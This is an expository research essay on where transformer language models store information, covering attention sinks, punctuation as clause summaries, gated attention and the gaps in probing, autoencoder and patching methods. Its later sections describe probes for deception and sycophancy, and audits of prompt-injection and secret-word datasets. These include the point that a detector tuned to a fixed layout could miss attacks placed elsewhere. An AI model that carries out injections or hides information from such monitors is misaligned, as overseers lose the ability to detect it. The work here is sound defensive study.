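Barbero, who also led the work on sinks and over-mixing, had earlier connected such routes to a model's sensitivity to each token. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on how much the final vector at position $n$, written $y_n$, can change when the starting vector at position $i$ changes:

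$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial h_i^0} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{\text{routes from } i \text{ to } n} \;\; \prod_{\text{steps}} \bar a$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\bar a$ is the attention weight for one step after rescaling, plus one if the information stays at the same position. The proof assumes that normalisation is constant and that the attention weights don't depend on the input. It gives only an upper limit, so while a token with few or weak routes must have little influence, a token with many routes may also have little.

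Only 9 of the 45 routes from "hates" to the full stop in this graph pass through the comma, and later positions can always attend to "hates" directly. The comma is therefore a bottleneck only if training gives most of the weight to those nine routes. A model can use the comma for the gist and the original words for details. GPT-OSS seems to do something like this, since it relied mostly on a word's own position for the word's identity.

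*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) cites work that explains over-squashing as a mismatch between a graph's shape and the task. A transformer's causal graph has no units larger than a token, but much of language depends on clauses. Summaries at delimiters could reduce that mismatch, though they would lose some detail.

Barbero and colleagues also describe a case where commas help for a different reason. They prove that two long sequences can end in almost identical vectors if the only difference is that one repeats the last token once more. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors approached the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated 1s. When the task was to copy a long string of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. The theorem is about repetition, so the commas may help only because they break it up.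 An arbitrary letter in their place might work just as well, and the result isn't evidence that the commas summarise the digits.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Existing experiments mostly average over all tokens or use tasks without ordinary punctuation. The explanations make different predictions about what would happen at individual delimiters:

| Test | Result | Explanation it would support |
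|---|---|---|
| Follow the same clause with a comma, "and" or a rare noun | The model uses all three equally | First complete position |
| The same test, with next words that are equally hard to predict | The model uses the comma most | Spare room |
| Compare delimiters before fixed and varied next words | The model uses only those before varied words | Next word needs the gist |
| Stop later losses from training the comma's vector | The summary disappears | Storage for later use |
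| Also give commas their own weights | The summary disappears only now | Shared weights |
| Ask for one word or for a combination of several | The model uses the comma only for the combination | Early combination |

"Uses" here means that patching the token changes the answer.

The gradient test should block gradients from later tokens' losses only at the commas. Myopic training blocks them everywhere, which also prevents the model from learning other two-step computations, so a missing summary could be a side effect of a weaker model. If the summary disappeared from the comma but appeared at the next word, with little change in the loss, later losses would explain why the model stores a summary, and the comma would be only a convenient place for it. If the loss rose and no other token stored the summary, the comma would have some advantage that its neighbours lack.

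## Models trained with added tokens or altered attention

Most of the tests proposed above would require retraining a model. Researchers have already retrained models in related ways, though usually to make them faster or more accurate. Some added tokens with no meaning of their own to see whether a model would learn to use the extra positions. Others limited which earlier tokens a position can attend to, or gave attention heads another way to do nothing when no token is relevant.

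### Gist, pause and filler tokens

In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL to compress an instruction into a few new "gist tokens" placed after it. They changed the attention mask so that later tokens could attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction. The models compressed instructions by up to 26 times with little loss in answer quality, and needed up to 40 per cent less computation.

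Training made the gist tokens useful by reducing prediction errors at later positions, without directly rewarding a good summary. Later losses could train the vector at a comma in the same way. But the mask meant that later positions could get the instruction only through the gist tokens. After "John hates parties," an ordinary model can still attend to "hates", so it has less need to store the clause at the comma.

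*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added copies of a learned "pause" token after the input and ignored the model's output until the last pause. A model with 1 billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks, including by 18 points on SQuAD (questions about a passage), 8 on CommonSenseQA and 1 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. These gains depended on using pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn to use positions that add no information, much as GPT-2 did with the padding zeros in the multiplication experiment. The scores don't show whether the pause positions store a summary of the question or compute part of the answer.

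In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to solve two algorithmic tasks using rows of dots in place of written reasoning. The transformers couldn't solve the tasks when they had to answer immediately. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required specific, detailed training examples. In late 2025, however, Ryan Greenblatt reported that some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, are somewhat better at solving mathematics problems without written reasoning when filler text comes before the answer. If so, large models may pick up some of this ability from their normal training.

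### Registers in image models

Image models provide a closer test of the idea that a model stores information where it has spare room. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that a few patches in large image models, mostly in plain background areas, had unusually long vectors. A classifier could identify an image's subject better from these vectors than from those of ordinary patches, but they were worse for recovering the patch's own position and pixels. The models seemed to have overwritten redundant patches with information about the whole image.

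Darcet and colleagues then retrained the models with registers, the extra tokens that Fel and colleagues later studied in DINOv2. The long vectors disappeared from the patches, and the models did better on tasks that need local detail. The spare-room explanation predicts this result, because a model with an empty position to use no longer has to give up a patch.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) achieves a similar effect without retraining. A small set of neurons produces the large activations, and Jiang and colleagues redirected those neurons' output to an extra, untrained token. The results were comparable to those of models trained with registers, so which patch a model overwrites may matter little. Using an extra token this way is easier in an image model, where any position can attend to the whole image. In a causal language model,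 an empty token at the start couldn't collect a clause's information in place of a comma, because the mask would prevent it from attending to the clause.

### Keeping only the separators

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) restricts attention without adding tokens, to test whether a model can do without most of the words it has already processed if it keeps the punctuation. To generate text, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. SepLLM keeps only those of the first few tokens, the most recent $n$ tokens, and every separator in between. The nine separators include commas, full stops and line breaks. A few hundred tokens after "John hates parties," a head can still attend to the comma but not to the three words before it.

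They first applied this rule to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt and on MMLU with five. Every restricted version also keeps the first three tokens.

| What the model keeps | Share of cache (GSM8K) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Separators and the last 256 tokens | 47.4% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
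| Every fourth token and the last 256 tokens | 49.1% | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| The last 380 tokens | 47.5% | 70.9% | 63.4% |

Keeping separators works better than the alternatives that use about the same amount of cache. The version that keeps every fourth token is a useful control because it also samples the whole text. But it can't distinguish whether the benefit comes from something about the separators themselves or only from their position at the ends of clauses. Keeping the last word of each clause instead of the separator would test this.

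The choice of separators also matters. Reducing the separator types from nine to four shrinks the cache from 47.4 to 37.9 per cent of its full size, with 76.7 per cent accuracy on GSM8K. Using only two types shrinks the cache by just another 1.5 percentage points, but accuracy falls to 70.7 per cent. A few positions therefore seem to account for most of the benefit. The cache figures may not be exact, since two tables in the paper give different values (26.0 and 31.9 per cent) for the version with a 256-token window and no separators.

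Other ways of choosing which tokens to keep also work well. A method called H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention, whether or not they are punctuation. With 47.5 per cent of the cache, it scores 76.3 per cent, less than a point below SepLLM, although the gap is about two points under stricter rules for the answer's format. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the tokens H2O keeps are separators.

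### What the separators preserve

Chen and colleagues conclude that separators hold condensed information about the text before them. However, a GSM8K question and the solution written so far will usually fit within the last 256 tokens, so the model can still attend to the whole problem. It loses most of the text of the eight worked examples. The separators may therefore preserve little more than the style and format of a solution. That would agree with Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that Llama 2 does nearly as well when it can attend only to the labels and template tokens of its examples. The model might do much worse if it needed specific details from the examples, such as how many clips Natalia sold.

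A needle-in-a-haystack test suits this question better because the model has to retrieve one specific fact from a long text. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM usually succeeds, and they take this as evidence of compression because the cache no longer holds the words that state the fact. But the Llama version in this test has full attention in its first two and last two layers, and the Pythia-160M version has it in its first and last, so those layers can attend to the words directly. Repeating the test with the restriction in every layer would show whether the separators can supply the fact.

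### Natural summaries or trained ones

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with ordinary attention, so the results without retraining reflect how it already used punctuation. They show that its separators carry some useful information about distant text, though perhaps not much detail. The experiments with further training, like those with gist tokens, show what a model can learn to do when the mask forces it to.

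In the main experiment of this type, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-160M from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. One of their tests was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a short passage.

| Attention during training | Share of cache | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 33.3% |
| First tokens and the last 64 | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| First tokens, separators and the last 64 | 25.4% | 29.0% |
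| First tokens, separators and the last 128 | 32.3% | 33.2% |

Adding the separators raises accuracy by 2.2 points, and doubling the window raises it by another 4.2, even though the larger window adds less to the cache than the separators do. But a window of 128 tokens covers most or all of a typical LAMBADA passage, so the last row is hardly a test of summaries. Comparing the middle two rows is more informative, though the version with separators also keeps more tokens.

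Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with the restricted attention. After 200 steps, the instruction-tuned model scored 77.6 per cent on GSM8K under the stricter rules, compared with 77.2 before, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The base model reached 56.0 per cent after 500 steps, compared with 54.4 for the original with full attention, which wasn't fine-tuned, so the training data may explain the gain. Chen and colleagues don't give the base model's score under the restriction before fine-tuning, which would show how much it had to learn.

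Their explanation of why untrained models summarise at separators is weaker than their results. They argue that because a model has to produce commas and full stops often, these tokens must have high attention values, which makes them absorb more of the text. But how often a model produces a token depends on the final vector at the position before it, not on how much attention the token receives once it is in the text.

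Separators and the sink at the first token seem to have different functions, since keeping the separators didn't make up for losing the sink. In a version of SepLLM for very long texts, removing the four initial tokens raised perplexity at 20,000 tokens from 8.8 to 12.5 with separators, and from 8.9 to 10.9 without them.

### Letting a head switch off

If heads need sinks because their attention weights must add up to one, a head with another way to do nothing shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's result by a learned gate before it returns to the residual stream:

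$$o_i = \Big(\Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) \odot \sigma(\tilde h_i W_g)\Big) W_O$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\tilde h_i$ is the normalised vector at position $i$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives numbers between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a head with no relevant tokens would have added a vector of length 10 unless it put nearly all its attention on a sink. A gate of 0.02 reduces that vector's length to 0.2, regardless of where the head attends.

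Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. They tried several versions of the gate. In the table, the largest activation is an average over layers.

| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On the output, separate for each head | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
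| On the output, shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |
| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |

The gate that can't go below 0.5 is the most informative comparison. It adds the same kind of operation but never lets a head switch off, and the sink remains almost as strong as without a gate. This is good evidence for the no-operation account. This version still achieves nearly half of the full improvement in perplexity, so removing sinks isn't the only benefit of gating. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part of the improvement to the extra non-linearity between the value and output matrices.

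The gate on the value vectors reduces the largest activation by 88 per cent but attention to the first token by only about a third. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites these figures as evidence that activation size and attention to the first token can change separately. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token, but in their own figures it falls from 46.7 to 29.7 per cent. The first token is still a strong sink at 30 per cent, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' evidence that sinks don't need spikes (very large activations).

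The difference is probably because a gate on the value at position $j$ depends only on that position. It can shrink what the first token contributes to every later position, but it can't switch a head off at "very" and leave it on at "feels". The output gate can, because it depends on the position collecting the information.

Changing a model after training can give a different result. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that limiting the size of the massive activation in a trained Pythia-410M generally weakened the sink. The two findings are compatible because Pythia had learned to build its sink with a massive activation, whereas a model trained with a value gate can learn to build one without it.

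### When a gate stays open

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tested an output gate in models with roughly one million parameters. The gate probably failed to weaken the sink because training never taught the models to close it. Its average value was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in the large model that Qiu and colleagues trained.

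The same study also changed the training objective. Ordinary models, trained to predict the next token at every position and to answer a question at the end, gave an average of 31.6 per cent of their attention to the first token. This fell to 4.9 per cent when only the final answer counted in training. The drop also fits the no-operation account, because there is less unused attention to put somewhere when a head rarely has to produce anything useful. But the figure varied greatly across the three ordinary training runs (45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent), and neither version learned the retrieval task well. Both got about a third of answers right, while picking a value from the text at random would get a quarter right.

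### Does removing the sink harm memory?

Removing the first-token sink did not harm performance on long inputs in tests by Qiu and colleagues, which suggests that models don't need it to keep track of distant text. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, then adapted them to contexts of 32,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, the gated model, which lacks the sink, scored 79.8 at that length and the ordinary model scored 79.5. After they extended the context to 128,000 tokens without more training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary model 31.7.

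These models can therefore carry information over 32,000 tokens without a strong sink, but the result doesn't show that they carry it through punctuation. The large gap at 128,000 tokens may have more to do with the method of extending the context, which changes how the model encodes position. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models rely on sinks to adjust their attention and that the sinks don't adapt well to this change.

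### Learned sink terms

Another approach changes the softmax itself. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a proposal by Miller in 2023 to add a constant to the denominator, so that the weights no longer have to add up to one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS replaces the constant with a learned number $s$ for each head:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{e^{s} + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

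Suppose that $s = 3$ and a head gives each of three tokens a score of 0. Each token gets a weight of about 0.04, for a total of 0.13, and the remaining 0.87 goes to no token. If one of the tokens has a score of 6 instead, its weight is about 0.95, so the head can still attend strongly to a matching token. *Heads of Security* (2026) confirms that GPT-OSS discards the share assigned to $s$ and doesn't rescale the other weights.

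OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents the term and gives the same purpose for it, letting a head pay no attention to any token. It also reports that layers alternate between letting a position attend to all earlier tokens and limiting it to a window of 128 tokens.

Even so, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that the first token remains a sink in GPT-OSS-20B, where it receives a large share of attention, particularly in the middle layers. The share rises and falls from layer to layer, perhaps because the first token is often outside the 128-token window. The paper suggests that GPT-OSS keeps the sink because the learned term has no value vector. A head can use the term to add nothing, but under the bias account of sinks it also needs to add the same fixed vector in every text, which the term can't provide.

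Results from gated models suggest another possibility, that a head may need to adjust separately at each position how much attention it withholds. The first token's key allows this because its score depends on the query. The number $s$ is the same whatever the text, so with $s$ alone a head would have to raise or lower its scores for all the real tokens at once. A gate that was also the same for every input still left 36.4 per cent of the attention on the first token.

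*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested a learned key instead of a learned number. Each query can match this extra key to a different degree, and the key received the attention that would otherwise have gone to the first token. Even a key with only one learnable entry attracted much of it. But when all the heads in a layer had to share the same extra key and value, the sink moved back to the first token, so it seems to matter that each head has its own.

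### Full stops in a model with a learned sink term

GPT-OSS-20B is one of the seven models in which McCoy and colleagues recovered every simple sentence from the vector at its full stop. Its attention heads have a learned alternative to a sink token, so this result may suggest that a full stop can hold a sentence without being a sink, and that summaries don't need a sink token anywhere in the text.

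The inference is weak, though, because GPT-OSS still has sinks. At most, the decoding results show that sentences can still be recovered from full stops in an architecture with a learned sink term. Measuring how much attention those full stops receive would make the results more relevant. The decoder also recovered the simple sentences at the first layer, before the middle layers where the first-token sink is most noticeable, so that part of the result may have little to do with sinks.

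The gated models are better suited to this question because they have almost no first-token sink. Qiu and colleagues measured attention, activations and benchmark scores in these models, but not what the models store at punctuation. The best evidence that a model uses commas comes from Pythia, which has sinks.

Qiu and colleagues have released models without sinks, so researchers could repeat the comma-patching experiment on a gated model and an otherwise identical ungated one, if both can solve the stories about John and Mary. If the commas mattered equally in both, summaries wouldn't depend on sinks. If they mattered less in the gated model, the extra attention that delimiters receive may help make them useful for storage. The commas could also matter more in the gated model, because a delimiter without a massive activation keeps more of its context after normalisation.

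## What interpretability methods miss when they read only content words

If a researcher collected activations only at "hates" and "parties", no later analysis of that data could recover whatever Pythia-2.8b stores at the comma. Researchers usually leave punctuation out because of an earlier decision, such as which vector a probe reads, which activations go into a training set or which words a figure colours. They rarely leave it out because they have checked that it holds nothing. A researcher who includes every token can make the opposite mistake and treat an attention sink as a meaningful position.

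### Probes and the choice of pooling

A transformer produces one vector per token, but a probe usually has to give one score per text. Last-token pooling uses only the final vector. Mean pooling averages all the vectors, so a comma counts as much as a word like "hates". Maximum pooling keeps the largest value, and learned pooling trains weights that set how much each token counts.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the first three in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The probes classified TruthfulQA answers as true or false and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.

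| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

Maximum pooling lost in all six cases, whereas Goldberg and colleagues' strongest-token detector beat the last token almost everywhere. This may be because the two studies fitted their directions at different tokens. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a direction to last-token vectors and then used it to score every token in the text. Suppose that such a direction gives +1 at the end of a positive review and −1 at the end of a negative one, but gives 3 at the word "I" in either. The maximum is then 3 for both reviews, and the probe can't tell them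 apart. Goldberg and colleagues fitted their directions inside labelled passages, so their mismatch arose when they used those directions at the last token.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that they never fitted a direction to all the token positions, so their result doesn't show that maximum pooling would lose if they had. The comparison with the mean is fairer, because they refitted the direction to the averaged vectors. The mean scored slightly higher on sentiment in every model, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it scored lower on truthfulness. They suggest that averaging does little harm on sentiment because a review expresses its sentiment throughout.

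When researchers refit the probe for each pooling rule, maximum pooling sometimes gives the most accurate result. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news articles. For maximum pooling, they took the largest value of each vector entry across the tokens and trained a probe on the resulting vector. The best environmental probe used the last token (95.1 per cent accuracy with Qwen-3-8B), while the best social and governance probes used the maximum (92.2 per cent with Qwen-3-8B and 86.4 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B). These figures have a margin of error of one to two points, so the ranking may not hold on new data. They also built paragraphs with a known number of sentences about a topic, and the probe's mean-pooled score tracked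 that number better than the other method they tested. Mean pooling is therefore a natural choice for measuring how much of a text concerns a topic, though maximum pooling is more natural for detecting whether the topic comes up at all.

The position of the evidence in the text also matters. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each probe on a dataset unlike its training data. These are the AUROC scores for logistic regression:

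| Behaviour | Test data | Last token | Mean | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar (same answer, different instructions) | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception | Roleplaying (different answers) | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes | Anthropic-HH (real conversations) | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

The last token does worst at detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence can be in any part of the text. In the sycophancy test, a user claims, for example, that 18 − 12 = 5, and the reply either agrees or gives 6. The two replies differ only in the final number, so averaging over tokens mixes one informative word with many uninformative ones. The best probe on this test (0.879) used a simple difference of averages at the last token. Judging by the paper's token counts, that token is the full stop. A probe restricted to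 words would have excluded it. Such a probe might have done as well by reading the number itself, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't test that position separately.

The evidence for using the mean is clearer for text that the model writes itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B image captions and asked it to imagine the scenes. They measured whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images that a vision model also represents as similar. The average over 128 generated tokens did better than any single token, maximum pooling or attention pooling. Averaging the prompt tokens brought no such gain, and the prompt average scored 0.184 on their alignment measure, compared with 0.410 for the generated text. Wang and colleagues infer that information is spread over the generated tokens. In a prompt, the early tokens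 have access to only part of the caption, so including them in the average may cancel any benefit.

Learned pooling should in principle remove the need to choose which tokens to read, since training can put weight on whichever tokens help. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, used it to detect toxic prompts in the ToxicChat dataset. With Llama-3.2-3B, fixed pooling reached an F1 score of 73.5, a simple learned weighting 80.5 and a multi-head attention probe 84.5. The three methods ranked in the same order with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the learned versions also choose how to weight the layers, and the largest adds 35 million parameters, compared with about 3,000 for fixed pooling. Some of the gain must come from the extra capacity. A learned probe also can't put weight on a token that the researcher removed before training.

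None of these studies directly compares punctuation with words. They could make this comparison by averaging the activations at words and at punctuation separately in each text, then fitting a direction to each average. If the punctuation average scored 0.95 on sentiment, a probe that read only words would have missed a good second source of sentiment information.

### When the direction hides the information

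A probe can also read the right position and still find nothing. In Gemma, Sadeghi and Becker found that the plain difference between class averages hardly worked at the last token, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness. Their best direction there reached about 0.97. It adjusts the difference $\Delta\mu$ for how widely the examples vary within each class:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

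Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, $I$ is the identity matrix and a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger adjustment.

Suppose, for example, that the classes differ by 1 in the first of two entries, where the standard deviation is 1, and by 10 in the second, where it is 100. The plain difference is (1, 10), which puts most of its weight on the noisy second entry. Along that direction, the class averages are 101 apart and the standard deviation is about 1,000, which gives an AUROC of 0.53 if the values are normally distributed. With $\lambda = 0$, the adjusted direction is (1, 0.001), and the AUROC rises to 0.76.

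The adjustment could matter a great deal for tokens, such as some delimiters, that have unusually large activations in a few channels. A researcher who measured a comma with a plain difference of averages might conclude that it held no information about the concept, when a better direction would have detected it. Adding the plain difference to Gemma's activations still changes its behaviour, so a direction can affect the output even if it is nearly useless for detecting a concept.

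### Sparse autoencoders and the label "full stop"

A sparse autoencoder, like the one that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2, finds its own directions instead of starting from a chosen concept. In a common version, the encoder computes a list of activations $f$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b', \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

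ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second part of the loss penalises every activation, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers usually name each direction, or feature, by looking at the texts where it is most active.

This can lose a summary stored at a comma at three points. The first is the selection of training data. Researchers often leave out the first token, and some also leave out any token whose vector is far longer than usual. This is reasonable because a few such tokens could dominate the squared error used in training. A single spike of 3,818, the largest that Sun and colleagues measured in their baseline model, adds as much to the squared length as about 1,460 ordinary vectors of length 100. Leaving out the first token loses little, but leaving out every long vector is riskier if some of them are at full stops, though the spike may leave those full stops with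 little usable context anyway. Leaving out all the special tokens can be worse, because in a chat model these include the final template token, where Zhao and colleagues found a refusal signal.

The second is the penalty on activations. Suppose the dictionary has a direction for negative feeling, at right angles to the other directions in use, and a vector has a component $c$ along it. The activation that minimises the loss is then $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. In the invented vectors from the first section, the component is 2 at "hates" and 1 at the comma. With $\lambda = 3$, the feature's activation is 0.5 at "hates" and zero at the comma. Anyone searching for the feature would conclude that the negative feeling is only at "hates", although the comma has half as much of it. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features can miss it in a similar way, because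 features for the comma's grammar may fill the available places.

The third is the label. A feature might be active at full stops, but only after a sentence in which someone dislikes something. In its top examples, the highlighted token would always be a full stop, while the sentences before it might be about parties, vegetables and a neighbour's dog. A person or a language model asked for a short label could easily write "full stop" and miss the dislike.

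The usual check is to have someone predict where the feature is active from the label alone, and it might not catch the error. Suppose the test uses 50 tokens where the feature is active and 50 chosen at random from a text in which one token in 20 is a full stop. Someone using the label "full stop" would classify all 50 active tokens correctly and about 47 or 48 of the others, an accuracy of 97 or 98 per cent. If the other 50 were all full stops after sentences without dislike, accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, showing that the label leaves out the dislike.

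There seems to be no published count of how many features labelled as punctuation in fact depend on the preceding clause. Researchers have identified such features by looking beyond the token or patch where they were active. Anthropic found "rabbit" features active at a line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Fel and colleagues found one that is active all over an image except on the rabbit. An easy first test would take every feature with a punctuation label and measure how much its activation varies among identical full stops, since a feature that only detects full stops should vary little.

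### Heatmaps and patching

A heatmap colours each token by its concept activation or by its estimated contribution to an output. There are often good reasons to leave some tokens uncoloured, but a token with no measurement then looks the same as one with a score near zero. In their heatmap for deception, Bajwa and Poesio colour only the tokens that their probe was allowed to use, which are 7 of 56 in one training example. The system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so including it would have made detection trivial. Leaving out punctuation can also hide part of a concept. If negative sentiment in "John hates parties," has an activation of 2 at "hates" and 1 at the comma, a heatmap of the words alone would leave out a third of the total. Adding the comma's score to the word before it would wrongly make "parties" appear negative.

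Patching only the content words can overstate or understate their role, depending on the layer. If a researcher changes "hates" to "loves" in the input, every later vector changes too. The output changes fully, and the whole effect is attributed to the word, including the part that reaches the output through the comma. If the researcher instead patches "hates" halfway through the model, the comma's vector has already collected the old information and still passes it on, so the measured effect is too small. In Pythia's mood stories, for instance, patching the words while holding the commas fixed had only about half the effect of patching both.

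A researcher who patched only the content words at each layer would find that the effect faded with depth. This could mean that the model had finished with the information by the middle layers, or that the information had moved to a comma. Distinguishing the two requires patching the comma. Patching needs a separate run for every position and layer, so it is tempting to test only the words that seem relevant. Testing groups of tokens first (all the content words, all the punctuation, everything else) takes three runs per layer and shows where a finer search is worthwhile.

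### Which vectors to translate into words

Natural language autoencoders, a method from 2026, turn a single token's vector into a short paragraph. One model, the verbaliser, writes an explanation of the vector, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from that explanation alone. The verbaliser is first trained to imitate explanations written by another language model, then rewarded when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The explanations average 130 tokens each, so explaining every token in a long conversation is slow, and researchers have to choose which positions to explain. Some earlier studies used only the last position before the answer, while others used eight evenly spaced ones.

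In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead explained every token, including those in the chat template, and checked which explanations were useful. They produced 4.7 million explanations for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Two of the datasets contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to replace the model's instructions. A third, Liars' Bench, contains honest and dishonest replies. For the last dataset, the researchers used versions of the models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. A separate language model judged each explanation separately on whether it described the threat.

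They then tried to predict which positions would give a relevant explanation. They compared thirteen signals from the model's own computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token, its attention to the first few tokens and the size of its activations, with a simple classifier. The classifier used only the token's position and whether it belonged to the system message, the user's message, the template or the reply. It had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset.

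The comparison slightly favoured the classifier, which combined ten kinds of input and learned a weight for each, while for each signal the researchers fitted only whether high or low values were better. Even pairs of signals did worse than the classifier in most cases. On the three datasets where relevant explanations are uncommon, with eight explanations per conversation, 49 per cent of the positions the classifier chose by structure gave a relevant explanation, compared with 39 per cent for the best pair of signals and 19 per cent for random choice. A more serious limit is that each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, so the classifier may have learned a layout that an attacker needn't follow.

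With only 5 per cent of the positions, Torrielli and colleagues report these success rates as a share of what explaining every position achieves:

| Dataset | Structure, at least one relevant explanation | Random choice, at least one | Structure, at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

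On these three datasets, 5 per cent of the positions keep at least 95.8 per cent of the success rate. On Liars' Bench the figure is 81.3 per cent, probably because the evidence of a lie is spread over the conversation. Success is easy to achieve by chance, though. An OpenPromptInjection conversation has roughly 140 tokens, so 5 per cent is seven positions, and about 18 per cent of all explanations in that dataset count as relevant. Seven random picks would include at least one relevant explanation with a probability of $1 - 0.82^7$, or about 75 per cent. On Tensor Trust, random choice does equally well, so that result doesn't support the case for structure.

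A relevant explanation also isn't always evidence of an attack. In OpenPromptInjection, the system message gives the model its legitimate task, which is often enough to meet the judge's criterion about instructions. Between 28 and 47 per cent of explanations in the system message count as relevant, more than the average for the whole conversation, so a classifier that favoured the system message could score well without finding the injection. Explanations that explicitly name an attack or a hidden instruction are very rare, between 5 and 181 in about 110,000 for each model. But at least 80 per cent of them are inside the injected text, and in three of the models nearly all are.

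### What template tokens contribute

The results for template tokens are less complete than the headline figures suggest. Torrielli and colleagues treat the template tokens between the last word of the conversation so far and the start of the reply as a separate region, which they call the boundary. Their chosen pair of signals ranks the boundary above the rest of the input in all four models on OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust, and in three of the four on the secret-word task. These rankings show where the signals score highest, but they don't measure how often the explanations at the boundary are useful.

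They report the actual rates for the boundary only on Liars' Bench. In Gemma-3-27B, 3.6 per cent of explanations at the boundary were relevant, compared with 0.9 per cent in the input. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 4.2 and 2.2 per cent. An explanation at a template token was therefore about two to four times as likely to be relevant as one in the input, though it still rarely was. On the same dataset, the signals wrongly ranked the boundary well below the input. The rankings on the other three datasets are therefore weak evidence that template tokens are good places to look.

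The text itself still matters. Within the user's message in OpenPromptInjection, explanations were relevant 13 to 66 times as often inside the injected text as outside it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 34.3 and 1.6 per cent. An auditor who inspected only template tokens would miss most of this information. The comparison shows that the vectors are most informative near the relevant words, but it doesn't isolate content words, because the injected text has its own commas and full stops.

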